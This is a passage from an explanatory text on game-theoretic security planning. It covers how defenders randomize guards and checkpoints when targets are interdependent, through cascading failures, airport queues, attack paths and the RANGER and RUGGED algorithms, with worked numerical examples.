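The isolated plan guards the substation only two-sevenths of the time because its payoffs put the loss there at 4. An attacker who knows what the substation feeds will strike it, and the defender's expected loss is 9 × 5/7 = 45/7, or about 6.43, instead of the 2.86 calculated from the isolated payoffs. Choosing which target to guard by a fair coin flip would reduce the expected loss to 5. The corrected plan sets 10(1 − c) equal to 9c, where c is the probability of covering the terminal. This gives c = 10/19 and an expected loss of 90/19, or about 4.74.

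Overlooking a single power line causes almost as large a loss as swapping the values of the two sites did in the previous section (7.14), and it is a much easier mistake to make.

These figures assume that the attacker knows about the line. If he thinks the substation is worth 4, the defender can cover the terminal slightly less than 5/7 of the time, and he will attack the terminal, where she expects to lose only about 2.86. This plan would be risky because power lines are hard to hide, and if he knows about this one, her expected loss is back to 6.43.

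### Queues that security creates

ARMOR's payoffs can change from one time slot to the next, but within a slot the guards' actions don't change a target's value.

Airport queues are a counterexample to the isolation assumption. After the March 2016 bombing of Brussels Airport, Henry Willis and Michael Brown of the research organisation RAND wrote in *Out of Line* (2016) that people standing in line are an attractive target themselves. They cited RAND's 2004 study of Los Angeles airport, which had concluded that where a bomb goes off matters more than its size. Security helps to produce the crowds. Lines at the airport got worse when officials tightened security after the 2001 attacks, and explosives-detection machines took up as much as 40% of the space in some terminal lobbies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3rd Risk Warning for LAX in 3 Years*. The 2004 study estimated that cutting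 the baggage check-in wait from 15 minutes to one would more than halve the number of people a bomb there could kill, the newspaper reported in *Plan to Hike Security at LAX Faulted*.

Suppose tighter screening lowers the expected loss from an attack at the gates from 10 to 5, but the longer queue raises the loss from an attack in the lobby from 4 to 8. A model with fixed values would keep the lobby loss at 4 and predict a worst loss of 5. In fact, the attacker would choose the lobby and the defender would lose 8. Screening would then reduce the worst loss by 2 instead of the predicted 5, and a slightly longer queue would eliminate even that gain.

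The vehicle checkpoints that ARMOR schedules could have the same side effect if they hold up traffic near the terminals. RAND's *Implementing Security Improvement Options at Los Angeles International Airport* recommended both permanent checkpoints with bomb detectors and less crowding in unsecured areas.

### Two attacks at once

ARMOR and the Coast Guard's system both model only one attack at a time. If two attacks can happen at once, randomizing can stop being the best plan. In the original running example, without the power line, suppose the attacker can hit the terminal and the substation at the same moment. The single team can save only one, so it should stay at the terminal permanently, which limits the loss to 4. The randomized plan that was best against one attack would lose 40/7, or about 5.71, on average.

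Korzhyk and colleagues model several simultaneous attacks by adding up the payoffs from each. This works for two separate buildings but not for a piece of equipment and its spare, because losing both does more harm than the sum of losing each alone.

North Hyde ran on two large transformers and kept a third ready to switch in if either failed, so losing one should not have cut off any customers. But the burning transformer damaged its neighbour, and 28 minutes after the first failure the protection systems switched off both of the others. More than 71,000 customers lost power. A model that considers one attack at a time would give each transformer almost no value because the spare covers for it, and adding the three values would still give a total close to zero. In *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, Wang and Shroff (2017) object both to considering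 only single attacks and to simply adding the values of targets. A later section on networks that can reroute discusses non-additive losses.

### Guards who protect their neighbours

On 1 November 2013 a gunman entered Terminal 3 at Los Angeles airport, killed a screening officer and wounded three other people. The emergency calls began at 9:20. By 9:22 officers were converging on the terminal through several entrances, and at about 9:25 they had the gunman in custody. Los Angeles World Airports, the city agency that owns the airport, gives this timeline in its review, *Active Shooter Incident and Resulting Airport Disruption* (2014). The damage at Terminal 3 depended on how quickly officers could get there from wherever they were, and the statement about terminal 1 rules out that kind of dependence.

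A patrol boat escorting one ferry also protects any other ferry within a certain radius. Gan, An and Vorobeychik (2015) built a general model of such cases in *Security Games with Protection Externalities*. It keeps the usual four payoffs for each target and adds a table showing, for every pair of targets, whether a guard at one also protects the other. A target counts as guarded if at least one guard stands there or at another target from which a guard protects it.

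Suppose three terminals stand in a row, each worth 6 to both attacker and defender, and one dog team protects the terminal it is in and those next door. A plan that treats the terminals as isolated sends the team to each a third of the time and predicts an expected loss of 4. But the middle terminal is always protected and each end terminal is protected two-thirds of the time, so the expected loss from an attack on an end terminal is 2. Keeping the team in the middle terminal protects all three and reduces the loss to zero.

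Leaving protection out of the model errs on the safe side, because in a zero-sum game it can only make the defender's result better than predicted. Leaving out a power line makes the result worse than predicted. The missed protection still leads the defender to waste guards, as the team in the example does whenever it visits an end terminal.

Finding the best plan becomes much harder when a guard at one target also protects its neighbours. The problem is easy when every guard can take any single post and protects only that post, as the section on air marshals explained. Gan and colleagues proved that with neighbours it is NP-hard, even if neighbours always protect each other. Their proof uses the set-cover problem, which asks whether K groups from a given collection can together include every item on a list. Each item becomes a target. Each group also becomes a target, and a guard there protects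 the group's items and all the other group targets. K guards can then protect every target at all times exactly when K groups cover the list.

The CLASPE algorithm adds guard placements only as needed, like the algorithm for air marshals. To find a useful placement, it posts guards one at a time, each where the guard adds the most weighted protection. This shortcut guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total when no weight is negative. Only the target that the defender wants the attacker to choose can have a negative weight, because guarding it may drive him away. CLASPE therefore runs the shortcut twice, first with that weight set to zero and then with a ban on any post that would protect the target, and keeps the better result. It uses a slower exact method only when the shortcut finds nothing to add, so the final plan is still optimal.

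In tests on random games, CLASPE solved cases with 200 targets in under 100 seconds, and the shortcut averaged at least 97% of the best total. Plans that ignored neighbours left the defender clearly worse off, even when few pairs of targets were neighbours. But Gan and colleagues chose the neighbours at random. In a real port or terminal, neighbours would be places close to each other, and ignoring them could hurt the defender more or less than it did in these tests.

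Models can represent partial protection of neighbouring assets. *Security Games with Protection Externalities* can do this with small changes to its algorithm, and *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (2025) uses weighted links to adjust each asset's protection for the state of the others.

### Separate games for separate layers

ARMOR schedules checkpoints in one game and dog teams in another. On the morning of the 2013 shooting, the airport police were running several randomly placed vehicle checkpoints. The review concluded that the gunman might have driven through one without being deterred or detected. It also warned that randomizing patrols has limited value unless the airport's other security measures are random and coordinated with them.

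How much coordination can help depends on the layout. Suppose each of two terminals has its own access road, and the police have one checkpoint and one dog team, both fully reliable. If the police place them by separate coin tosses, an attacker heading for either terminal has a one-in-four chance of meeting neither. If they toss once to place the checkpoint and always send the dogs to the terminal on the other road, he always meets one of them. Every road and terminal has a coverage of one half in both cases.

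If both roads lead to both terminals, one of the four combinations of road and terminal is open each day whatever the police do, so at least one combination must be open a quarter of the time or more. Separate coin tosses for the road and the terminal already achieve that minimum. Los Angeles airport is closer to this second layout because a single U-shaped roadway links all its terminals. Solving the two games separately may therefore reduce its security only slightly, provided the payoffs account for what the other layer catches.

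In the running example, if the checkpoints stop 30% of attackers bound for the terminal and none bound for the substation, the expected loss from an attack on the unguarded terminal falls from 10 to 7. The best coverage of the terminal then falls from 5/7 to 7/11.

### More than one defender

Each deployed program plans for one agency. At Los Angeles airport, the airport police work alongside several other agencies, including the city police, the TSA, the FBI and the customs service. At North Hyde, one company owned the transformers that failed, another ran the lower-voltage substations on the same site, and Heathrow had its own internal network. Lou and colleagues use the power grid as their main example because separate operators make their own security decisions, and a failure in one operator's part of the grid can bring down another's. They note that one-defender models would work perfectly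 well if those decisions did not affect one another. A later section examines what happens when they do.

### Wrong payoffs or the wrong game

Isolated models can be defended well against some of these objections. The assumption about terminal 1 is only that guards elsewhere don't affect the loss. This allows for damage that spreads, and an analyst can include the spread in the payoff.

Letchford and Vorobeychik (2012), in *Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets*, worked out when this is legitimate. The attacker must strike a single target, the losses at different targets must add up, and the probability that damage reaches another target must depend only on how the defender guards the target under attack. The defender's loss when target t falls is then

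effective value of t = worth of t + Σ_s (probability that s fails when t falls) × worth of s

where the sum runs over all other targets s. With these values in place of the old ones, the same solver finds the best plan. That is how the substation's 4 became 9. Letchford and Vorobeychik defend the third condition by arguing that security against outsiders often does little once an attack is already inside the system. It holds in the running example as long as a guard at the terminal can't keep the lights on.

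Suppose instead that a team at the terminal can start a backup generator. With one team and two sites, the team is at the terminal whenever the substation is unguarded, so damage no longer spreads from the substation to the terminal. The substation's value is 4 again, and the plan that treats the sites as isolated is correct.

With two teams and four sites, no single value for the substation works. Say the other sites are the terminal, a car park and a warehouse. If a coin toss sends the teams either to the terminal and the substation or to the other two sites, the terminal is unguarded whenever the substation is, and the expected loss from an attack on the substation is 9 × 1/2 = 4.5. If the plan instead pairs the terminal with the car park and the substation with the warehouse, a team is always at the generator when the substation is unguarded, and the expected loss is 4 × 1/2 = 2. Every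 site has a coverage of one half under both plans, so correcting the payoffs cannot capture the difference. The defender needs a model that tracks which sites are guarded together.

For each gap, a modeller can therefore check whether the loss from an attack still depends only on the target and its own guard. If it does, the payoffs were wrong and new numbers will fix them. If it doesn't, the structure of the game is wrong, and changing the payoffs won't be enough.

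| Assumption | Better payoffs are enough if | A different game is needed if |
|---|---|---|
| Damage stays at the target | The spread depends only on the guard there | Guards elsewhere can stop the spread |
| Values are fixed | They change with traffic, or with the guard at the same target | Guarding one target raises the loss at another |
| One attack at a time | Attacks come far enough apart to count as separate games | The attacker can strike several targets together |
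| Guards protect only their own post | Help takes equally long to arrive wherever the guards are | Nearby guards help more than distant ones |
| Separate layers | The other layer catches a known share of the attackers bound for each target | Coordinating the layers would catch more |
| One defender | The other defenders' plans are known and don't change | They respond to what this defender does |

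Even where better payoffs would be enough, whoever builds the model has to know them. The network companies at North Hyde knew that the substation supplied Heathrow, but they told NESO they hadn't known what losing that supply could do to the airport, though Heathrow's technical staff did. Britain's network operators also don't learn which of their customers the government classes as critical infrastructure, and in June 2025 the government had not finished mapping how its critical sectors depend on one another. An analyst who relied on the owner's records would have given the substation a value of 4.

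Outsiders can't check whether the deployed systems include such effects, because the formulas behind their payoffs are secret. These effects could matter a good deal at an airport. The 2013 shooting took place in one terminal and lasted a few minutes, but it disrupted about 1,500 flights and 171,000 passengers. If an attack on any terminal shuts the whole airport, every terminal's payoff should include the same extra loss. If the shutdown adds a loss of 20, two terminals worth 10 and 4 become worth 30 and 24, and the best coverage of the first falls from 5/7 to 5/9. The larger the shared loss, the closer the best plan comes to covering both terminals equally.

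When targets aren't independent, the defender may have to weigh every combination of security decisions together. *Additive Security Games* (2022) notes that games in which the losses from several targets don't simply add up have been studied much less. Similar criticism has been made of Colonel Blotto games, in which two players divide their forces among several contests. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a review of research on these games, calls the assumption of independent contests inadequate for networks, where an intruder may need only one weak point and the defender has to protect every point.

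## Damage that spreads from the attacked target

A target's effective value depends on how likely its failure is to bring down each of the other targets. In a large system, nobody can specify these probabilities directly, because a failure may spread through several intermediate targets and by more than one route. Letchford and Vorobeychik calculate them from the direct dependencies between targets, which engineers are more likely to know. They then put the effective values into the same kind of program that solves a model with isolated targets.

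### From a dependency map to effective values

The method starts from a dependency graph, in which each point is a target. A link from the substation to the terminal means the terminal depends on the substation. Each target has an intrinsic worth, and each link has a probability that failure spreads along it.

Failures follow a rule called the independent cascade, which researchers had mostly used to model epidemics and the adoption of new products. When a target fails, it has one chance to bring down each target that depends on it, with the probability assigned to that link. The same rule applies to each target that fails as a result, until no more targets fail, and failed targets do not recover during the process.

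Suppose the substation doesn't feed the terminal directly but supplies a pumping station and a control centre, and the loss of either can shut the terminal. Every link has a probability of 0.5. A failure at the substation reaches the terminal through the pumping station with probability 0.25, and through the control centre with probability 0.25. The two routes are independent, so the terminal fails with probability 1 − 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.4375. If the intrinsic worths are 4 for the substation, 2 for each of the intermediate sites and 10 for the terminal, the substation's effective value is

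4 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.4375 × 10 = 10.375

The table shows what this does to a plan for one guard team.

| Target | Intrinsic worth | Effective value | Coverage, isolated plan | Coverage, corrected plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substation | 4 | 10.375 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Terminal | 10 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Pumping station | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Control centre | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0.11 |

Under the isolated plan the attacker strikes the substation, and the expected loss is 7.41. The corrected plan reduces it to 6.22.

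Real maps have loops and too many routes to work out by hand, so Letchford and Vorobeychik simulate the cascades:

1. Toss a weighted coin for every link, keep the link with its probability, and otherwise delete it.
2. For each target, find everything a failure there could still reach along the remaining links, and add up the worths.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The average total for a target is its effective value.

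Tossing all the coins in advance gives the same result as following a cascade link by link, because failure can cross each link only once. It also saves work when failure can spread in both directions along a link. The remaining links then divide the map into separate groups, and an attack on any target in a group causes the same loss, so the program calculates that loss only once per group. In the researchers' tests, the plans stopped improving at about 1,000 simulations. If the map is a tree, with a single route between any two targets, the chance that failure spreads from one to the other is the product of the probabilities along that route, and no simulation is necessary.

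### From effective values to a guarding plan

An attack succeeds with a probability that depends on the protection at the target, so the expected loss is that probability times the target's effective value. Protection can vary in degree, as when a computer network has stricter or looser firewall settings. Letchford and Vorobeychik therefore let the defender choose among several levels of protection at each target, and they give each level a price instead of fixing the number of guards.

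They then solve one linear program per target, as in the isolated model. Each program now minimises the defender's expected loss plus the cost of protection, and its variables are how often to use each protection level at each site.

In a zero-sum game, the defender can use a simple test to decide how much protection to buy. Suppose full protection of any target costs c. To lower the worst expected loss by a small amount d, the defender has to add coverage of d/v at every target where the expected loss is currently highest, where v is the target's effective value. This is worthwhile as long as c times the sum of 1/v over those targets is below 1. In the four-site example, at a price of 2 the defender should protect all four sites all the time. At a price of 4 it should cover the substation and the terminal just enough to bring the worst loss down to 7, the value of the two unprotected sites,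 and above 10.375 it should buy no protection.

The same programs can allow for accidents. The defender estimates how likely the next failure is to be an accident rather than an attack, and how likely each target is to be the one that fails by accident. Guarding one site doesn't make an accident at another more likely, as it can with an attack. So if two sites are equally likely to fail by accident, a single crew that can prevent failures should always stay at the one with the higher effective value, whereas against an attacker it should divide its time. In Letchford and Vorobeychik's tests with accidents only, a plan designed for an attacker did clearly worse than the best plan.

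All of this depends on the previous section's assumption that only the defence at the attacked target affects the spread. Without it, each combination of guarded targets could need its own set of simulations, and 20 targets have about a million combinations. Letchford and Vorobeychik cite airline baggage as a case where the assumption is reasonable. Airlines rarely screen transferred bags thoroughly, so one airline's strict checks don't protect it from a bag that another airline accepted. Vorobeychik (2012) points out in *Strategic Analysis of Complex Security Scenarios* that vaccination is an exception, because it protects people from infection by their neighbours as well as from the original attack.

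### What ignoring the spread can cost

Suppose a small switching station, worth nothing itself, is the hub that feeds n − 1 targets worth 1 each. If the hub fails, all of those targets fail with certainty. The defender has one guard.

The isolated model gives the hub a value of 0, so its plan never guards the hub. An attacker who knows the layout strikes there, and the defender loses n − 1. If the guard always stays at the hub, the attacker can only strike one of the other targets, and the defender loses at most 1. Ignoring the links makes the loss ten times as large with ten dependent targets and a thousand times as large with a thousand.

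Randomizing adds almost nothing here. With ten dependent targets, the best mixed strategy has an expected loss of 100/101, or about 0.99. If the defender chooses among all eleven posts with equal probability, an attack on the hub causes an expected loss of 9.09, only slightly better than under the isolated plan.

The size of the mistake also depends on the strength of the links. If each link carries the failure with probability p, the isolated plan loses p × (n − 1). With ten dependent targets and p = 0.1, the loss is 1, and leaving out the links makes almost no difference.

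Vorobeychik's proof that the loss can grow in proportion to n uses a price for protection instead of a single guard. Every target, including the hub, is worth 1, and protecting any of them costs 2. A defender who treats the targets as isolated protects none of them, because that would mean paying 2 to save 1. The defender then loses n when the hub is attacked. Guarding the hub costs 2 and leaves the attacker a target worth 1, for a total loss of 3.

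The opposite mistake, assuming that damage spreads to a guarded target when the guard would in fact stop it, can do as much harm. In Vorobeychik's example, a hub worth n is surrounded by worthless targets from which failure can spread to it, and protection costs 1 per target. A defender who thinks a guarded hub would still fail if a neighbour did has to protect everything or nothing, and chooses nothing. A defender using the isolated model would have guarded the hub, which is the right choice in this case.

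### Tests on larger networks

Letchford and Vorobeychik ran most of their tests on zero-sum games in which the defender could either leave a target unprotected for free or protect it completely at a cost. They usually drew each target's intrinsic worth at random between 0 and 1 and gave every link a 0.5 probability of spreading damage. On random networks of 100 targets, plans that took the links into account did much better than plans that ignored them.

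The largest test used a map of the internet with 6,474 targets, each a separately run network, and 13,233 links. The simulations and linear programs together took less than an hour, which is fast enough for a plan that needs recalculating only when the network changes. However, the values and probabilities on this map were invented.

*Computing Optimal Security Strategies in Networked Domains* (2012) also reports tests of quicker rules on the same map. A common one protects the targets with the most links until the money runs out. It did much worse than the optimal plan when protection was expensive, because the number of links doesn't reflect what the targets at the other end are worth. Ranking targets by effective value and fully protecting each in turn did just as badly. A version that could protect targets part of the time came within about 4% of the optimum. The defender therefore had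 to divide protection sensibly among the targets as well as know which mattered most.

Vorobeychik models a car maker's seven-part supply chain. The firm values only the two finished cars, but a faulty part can spoil whatever contains it, so every part has an effective value. When an inspection costs 0.14, the firm inspects five of the seven parts some of the time. When it costs 0.02, the firm always inspects all of them. If the attacker instead values every part equally, then at the higher cost the firm inspects only the two parts at the start of the chain. It inspects these, although they matter least to the firm, because faults introduced there do the most damage by the attacker's values.

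Another map covers 18 sectors of American critical infrastructure, including energy, transport and national monuments, with 94 links drawn from government websites. The researchers gave each sector a worth of 0.2, 0.5 or 1, somewhat arbitrarily by their own account, and each link a 0.1 or 0.5 probability of spreading damage. At a protection cost of 0.2 per sector, the best plan left some sectors unprotected, including monuments and the defence industry. Vorobeychik then made monuments the only sector with any worth, to imitate the effect of successful lobbying. The best plan now fully protected nearly every sector, and total spending rose sharply, because monuments depend directly or indirectly on almost all the others.

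That result needs a very strong lobby. Protecting 16 sectors costs 3.2, so a defender would do this only if monuments were worth at least that much, which is over three times the highest value in the original map.

The third real network consists of 66 banks at the core of Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system, with 181 links based on the payments between them. As the cost of protecting a bank rose, total spending rose, fell, rose again and finally fell. At the first peak the defender protected every bank, but as the cost kept rising it stopped protecting the less important ones. By the second rise only the most connected banks were still protected, and they were too important to give up, so the defender spent more to keep protecting them. A budget based on last year's spending would not account for this pattern.

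In these tests, Letchford and Vorobeychik also found hardly any difference between networks with a few highly connected hubs and more evenly linked ones until protection became expensive. Earlier studies had found hub networks especially fragile under deliberate attack, but those studies left the hubs undefended, whereas a defender who knows the network guards them first. The number of links made a much larger difference. In random networks, losses jumped once targets averaged more than one link each. The 18 sectors have more than five each, and the researchers conclude that such a network is extremely difficult to defend.

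### Errors in the map and in the simulations

All of these results assume that the map is right. Letchford and Vorobeychik tested the effect of mistakes in it by giving every pair of targets a small probability of error. At an error rate of 1%, each link on the map has a 1% chance of not existing, and each pair without a link has a 1% chance of having one. On networks with an average of two links per target, this error rate made the defender much more vulnerable when links carried failure with probability 0.5, but made little difference when that probability was 0.1.

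Most pairs of targets have no link, so nearly all the errors add links to those on the map. In a network of 100 targets with two links each, a 1% error rate adds about one link per target, raising the number from two to about three. If each link carries failure with probability 0.5, a failed target would bring down one other on average through the mapped links alone, but 1.5 with the extra links included, and a cascade that grows at each step can spread through much of the system. With a probability of 0.1, the average rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and cascades still die out quickly.

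Missing links are usually more dangerous than false ones. In the example of the hub with ten dependent targets, a defender whose map omits the hub's links uses the isolated plan and loses 10 instead of about 1. If the map shows links that don't exist, the defender guards a worthless hub and loses 1, compared with an expected loss of 0.9 from rotating the guard among the other ten targets. An analyst who isn't sure whether a dependency exists should therefore lean towards including it, at least where it could affect many targets.

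The test probably understates the difficulty in practice. It assumes that the attacker is as uncertain about the network as the defender is, but an attacker with better information could target the links the defender has missed. It also scatters the errors at random, whereas the gap in what the network companies knew about Heathrow concerned everything the airport would lose if its supply failed.

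The simulations also add errors, and their effect depends on the payoffs. Vorobeychik proves that in a zero-sum game, if every estimated payoff is within e of the true one, the resulting plan is at most 2e worse than the best plan. The defender can therefore get as close to the optimum as she likes by running more simulations.

No such guarantee holds when the two sides value targets differently. In Vorobeychik's counterexample, the attacker gets the same payoff from two targets whether or not they are guarded. The defender loses K if he strikes the first one unguarded and nothing otherwise, and guarding a target costs K/2. If the payoffs are known exactly, she buys no protection, because a strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that he breaks the tie in her favour and strikes the second target. A tiny error in the payoff estimates can make him appear to prefer the first target, and she then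 pays K/2 to guard it. Vorobeychik counts that payment as a loss, but a defender who doubts that an indifferent attacker would choose the second target might consider it worthwhile.

### Several attacks, two networks, different aims

The method assumes a single attack. Vorobeychik and Letchford (2015), in *Securing interdependent assets*, treat it as a special case of a broader model in which the attacker can strike several targets at once and protection can also affect the spread. The broader model can be solved exactly only for very small networks, so they use approximations. They build the attacker's choice one target at a time, each time adding the target that increases the expected damage most, which guarantees at least 63% of the greatest possible damage. The defender no longer randomizes, and they improve its fixed plan by changing the protection of one target at a time, from many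 different starting points. On networks of 10 to 20 targets, Vorobeychik found no significant difference between these plans and the best fixed plan.

Using this approach on networks of 50 targets, Vorobeychik varied the number of simultaneous attacks. The defender spent little until the number passed a threshold, and then spending rose steeply. The threshold was higher when protection was more expensive. Losses could fall beyond the threshold because the defender was protecting nearly everything. A planner who prepares for one attack can therefore be badly underprepared for three or four, without being able to tell from the plan for one.

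Several recent models follow damage from one infrastructure system into another. *Attack-defense game of interdependent infrastructure systems considering cascading failures* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) models failures that spread within a power network, within a gas network and between the two. Payoffs depend on how badly an attack disrupts the combined system, so what happens in the power network can raise or lower a pipeline's importance. In a companion study, *Attack-defense game modeling framework from a vulnerability perspective to protect critical infrastructure* (2025), the defender can also increase the capacity of components, and does best by balancing that against guarding the critical ones. Clavijo Mesa, Wu and Zio extend the approach to coordinated attacks on energy and water systems.

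Wu and colleagues conclude that narrowing the gap in importance between nodes makes the system more resilient. Letchford and Vorobeychik found that networks were harder to defend when effective values were more alike. A small calculation with two targets, whose effective values add up to 14, suggests how both findings can hold even though they look contradictory.

| Effective values | Loss with no guard | Expected loss with one guard, best odds |
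|---|---|---|
| 10 and 4 | 10 | 2.86 |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 3.5 |

Evening out the values helps a defender who has no guards, because no target is worth much more than the others, but it hurts a defender who has a guard, because there is no longer an obvious target to protect. The effect also depends on how the gap closes, since lowering the 10 to 4, for example by installing a backup supply, reduces the loss in both columns.

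In *Network Security under Heterogeneous Cyber-Risk Profiles and Contagion* (Botteghi, Centonze and colleagues, 2026), the attacker and the defender each assign their own value to every node. The model can therefore represent an intruder who is after one particular server, whereas many contagion models assume that the attacker wants to infect as much as possible. Protection makes a node immune with some probability, and an infection then spreads to every vulnerable node it can reach without passing through an immune one.

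For small budgets, they derive a simple approximation to the best plan, in which protection at each node is proportional to the value that immunity there alone would save, averaged over all possible starting points. Consider three nodes in a row, each worth 1 to the defender. Without protection, an attack anywhere infects all three. If the middle node is immune, an attack on either end infects only that end and an attack on the middle fails, so the average saving is 7/3. If an end node is immune, the average saving is 5/3. The middle node should therefore get 7 units of protection for every 5 at each end. Smaller corrections account for pairs of nodes that block the spread together and for the attacker's values.

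In a network of three groups of ten nodes joined by two links, the nodes at the ends of those links got the most protection. The nodes the attacker valued most got less than one might expect. Botteghi and colleagues explain that the attacker avoids a direct assault and starts some distance away, so the defender's spending shifts elsewhere. The car maker's plan also put protection where the damage would start rather than where its value lay. However, the calculation for the three groups used the small-budget approximation, and the theory behind it assumes an attacker who spreads his attempts over many nodes, so it may not describe one who commits everything to a single entry point.

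For larger networks they replace the probability of infection with the expected number of routes from the attacked node, which is much faster to compute but overstates the risk where routes run in parallel. In the four-site example, adding up the two routes from the substation to the terminal would give 0.5 instead of 0.4375. Plans from the small-budget theory also limited infections better than a random reshuffling of the same budget when the simulated infection followed other rules, including one that let nodes recover. Random reshuffling is a weak baseline, but the result suggests that a plan can be useful without getting every detail of the spread right.

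### Disturbances that spread through control systems

In a power grid or water network, damage may spread without anything failing. Automatic controllers continually adjust each unit in response to its neighbours, so false data at one unit disturbs the rest. Nguyen, Hertzberg and Teixeira (2026), in *Centrality-based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems*, model this with differential equations instead of probabilities on links. In their basic model, each unit's state x moves towards those of its neighbours:

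rate of change of x_i = Σ_j a_ij × (x_j − x_i)

where the sum runs over the neighbours of unit i and a_ij is the strength of the connection. These adjustments never change the total of all the states. If an attacker gives one unit in a connected network of ten a single false push of size 10, the whole network eventually settles with every unit off by 1. The disturbance reaches every unit with certainty, and it becomes weaker as it spreads out.

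The defender chooses which units to monitor. The attacker, who has limited energy, then injects false data at one or more units to cause the largest total deviation across the network without pushing any monitored unit past its alarm threshold. The defender picks the monitors that minimize the harm from the attacker's best undetected attack.

Effective values can't represent this game, because a monitor at one unit limits what the attacker can do at another. The damage from an attack depends on the whole arrangement of monitors, and an exact solution has to consider every possible set of attacked units, which means 190 sets for 20 units and two attacks.

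Nguyen and colleagues therefore tested the shortcut of monitoring the most central unit. One measure of centrality is betweenness, the number of shortest routes between other units that pass through a unit. They generated 30 random networks for each size from 10 to 20 units, with one monitor and one or two attacked units. Monitors chosen by betweenness usually allowed at most 15% more damage than the best choice and cut computing time by about 90%. Taking the best of three centrality measures did slightly better and still saved about 70% of the time. On a standard test model of a power grid with 14 connection points, the shortcut gave point 4 instead of the best choice, point 2, but the difference in damage was under 2%. Monitoring point 8, a poor choice, allowed about 10% more damage than monitoring point 2.

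A rule based on connections did much better here than on the map of the internet, where protecting the most connected targets did badly. The comparison is not quite fair, because betweenness depends on the whole network, while a count of links depends only on a target's neighbours. The tests with control systems were also easier. Every unit counted equally towards the damage, so ignoring differences in value could not cause errors. The random networks were small and had about half of all possible links, which leaves less room for one unit to be much more important than the others. A defender has less reason to rely on betweenness if the network is large and sparse, or if its units differ greatly in value.

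## Attackers who move through a network

The effective values in the previous section suit damage that spreads by itself and that guards at other targets cannot stop. An intruder has to travel from one place to the next, so a guard anywhere along the way may catch him.

Suppose a service tunnel runs from the substation to the terminal. An intruder who gets into the substation disables it, at a loss of 4 to the defender, and then tries the tunnel. He gets through half the time. If the terminal is unguarded, he causes a further loss of 10 there, so the expected loss is 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, the same as when the substation fed the terminal.

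But as in the earlier example of the backup generator, the only team is at the terminal whenever the substation is unguarded. It catches the intruder as he leaves the tunnel, so the loss stops at 4, and the isolated plan, which covers the terminal with probability 5/7 and the substation with probability 2/7, is again the best. The plan built on the value of 9 covers the terminal with probability only 10/19, so an attacker who goes straight there causes an expected loss of 4.74.

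If the team at the terminal catches someone coming through the tunnel with probability b, the substation's value is 9 − 5b.

| Chance of catching him at the terminal | Value of the substation | Best coverage of the terminal | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.53 | 4.74 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.61 | 3.94 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.71 | 2.86 |

With more teams and sites, a single value for the substation may no longer be enough, as in the generator example. The model then has to include the intruder's route.

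### Attack paths and attack graphs

An attack path is a sequence of steps from a place where the attacker can enter to a target. An attack graph is a map of all the paths the attacker could take. In a city, its points are junctions and its links are streets. In a computer network, each point is a weakness or a machine the attacker controls, and each link is a way to get from one to another. The attacker chooses which links to take in an attack graph, whereas in the dependency graphs of the previous section, damage crossed each link with some probability. A later section covers attack graphs whose parts belong to different owners.

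*Urban Security* (Tsai, Yin and colleagues, 2010) models checkpoints on city roads as a game. The attacker picks a route, the defender places a limited number of checkpoints on roads, and the attack fails if any checkpoint lies on the route. The work responded to a practical problem in Mumbai, where the police had begun running a limited number of checkpoints around the city after the 2008 attacks.

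On a network, the defender and the attacker both have far too many options to list. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of 20 junctions with a road between every pair, which makes 190 roads. The defender can place five checkpoints on them in about 2 billion ways, and the attacker has about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ routes. The air marshals also had too many possible rosters to list, but their attacker only had to choose a flight.

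### Why odds for each road are not enough

Tsai and colleagues avoided the long lists by choosing only the probability of a checkpoint on each road. Their method, RANGER, adds up these probabilities along a route to estimate the chance of catching the attacker. A small map from the 2011 paper shows how this estimate goes wrong. Roads A, B and C all lead from the attacker's starting point to site 1, which is worth 1. Road D leads from there to site 2, which is worth 2. The defender has two checkpoints.

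RANGER puts a checkpoint on each of A, B and C with probability 3/5 and on D with probability 1/5. It estimates that an attacker heading for site 2 meets a checkpoint with probability 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5, so that the expected loss is 0.4 at either site. But whenever D has a checkpoint, one of the other three roads has one too, and an attacker who takes that road would meet both. The second checkpoint then adds nothing. Even if the program spreads these overlaps evenly, the chance of catching him is 11/15, and the expected loss at site 2 is 0.53. (The paper gives 0.8, which is the loss if D's checkpoint always appears together with the one on the same road.)

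The best plan puts a checkpoint on D a third of the time and has an expected loss of 4/9, about 0.44. RANGER's error grows with the value of site 2. If site 2 is worth 100, RANGER's odds lead to an expected loss of at least 16.9. Always guarding D and placing the other checkpoint at random on A, B or C would limit the expected loss to 0.67. RANGER's plan was suboptimal in 90% of 30 test games on a 45-junction map of part of Mumbai. Its average error was 215, with targets worth 500 on average.

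### Adding routes and placements only as needed

The 2011 paper's own algorithm, RUGGED, works with whole placements and whole routes but generates only some of them. The air marshal algorithm ASPEN did this for the defender's options, and RUGGED does it for both players with the double-oracle method. An "oracle" here is a program that finds one player's best reply to the other's current plan.

1. Start with a few placements and a few routes, and solve the small game that contains only these. The solution gives the defender's odds over the placements and the attacker's odds over the routes.
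2. Search all possible routes for the attacker's best reply to the defender's odds, and add it to the list.
3. Search all possible placements for the defender's best reply to the attacker's odds, and add that.
4. Solve the larger game, and repeat until neither search finds an improvement.

On the four-road map, route C–D follows road C and then road D to site 2, and the other routes end at site 1.

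| Round | Placements | Routes | Expected loss in the small game | New route | New placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A+D | A | 0 | B | none |
| 2 | A+D | A, B | 1 | none | A+B |
| 3 | A+D, A+B | A, B | 0 | C–D | none |
| 4 | A+D, A+B | A, B, C–D | 2/3 | C | B+C |

The loss moves up and down at first because each side keeps finding gaps in the other's short list, then settles at 4/9. When the method stops, each plan is a best reply to the other among all possible plans, so the two form an equilibrium of the full game. The method must stop eventually because, at worst, it lists every possible plan.

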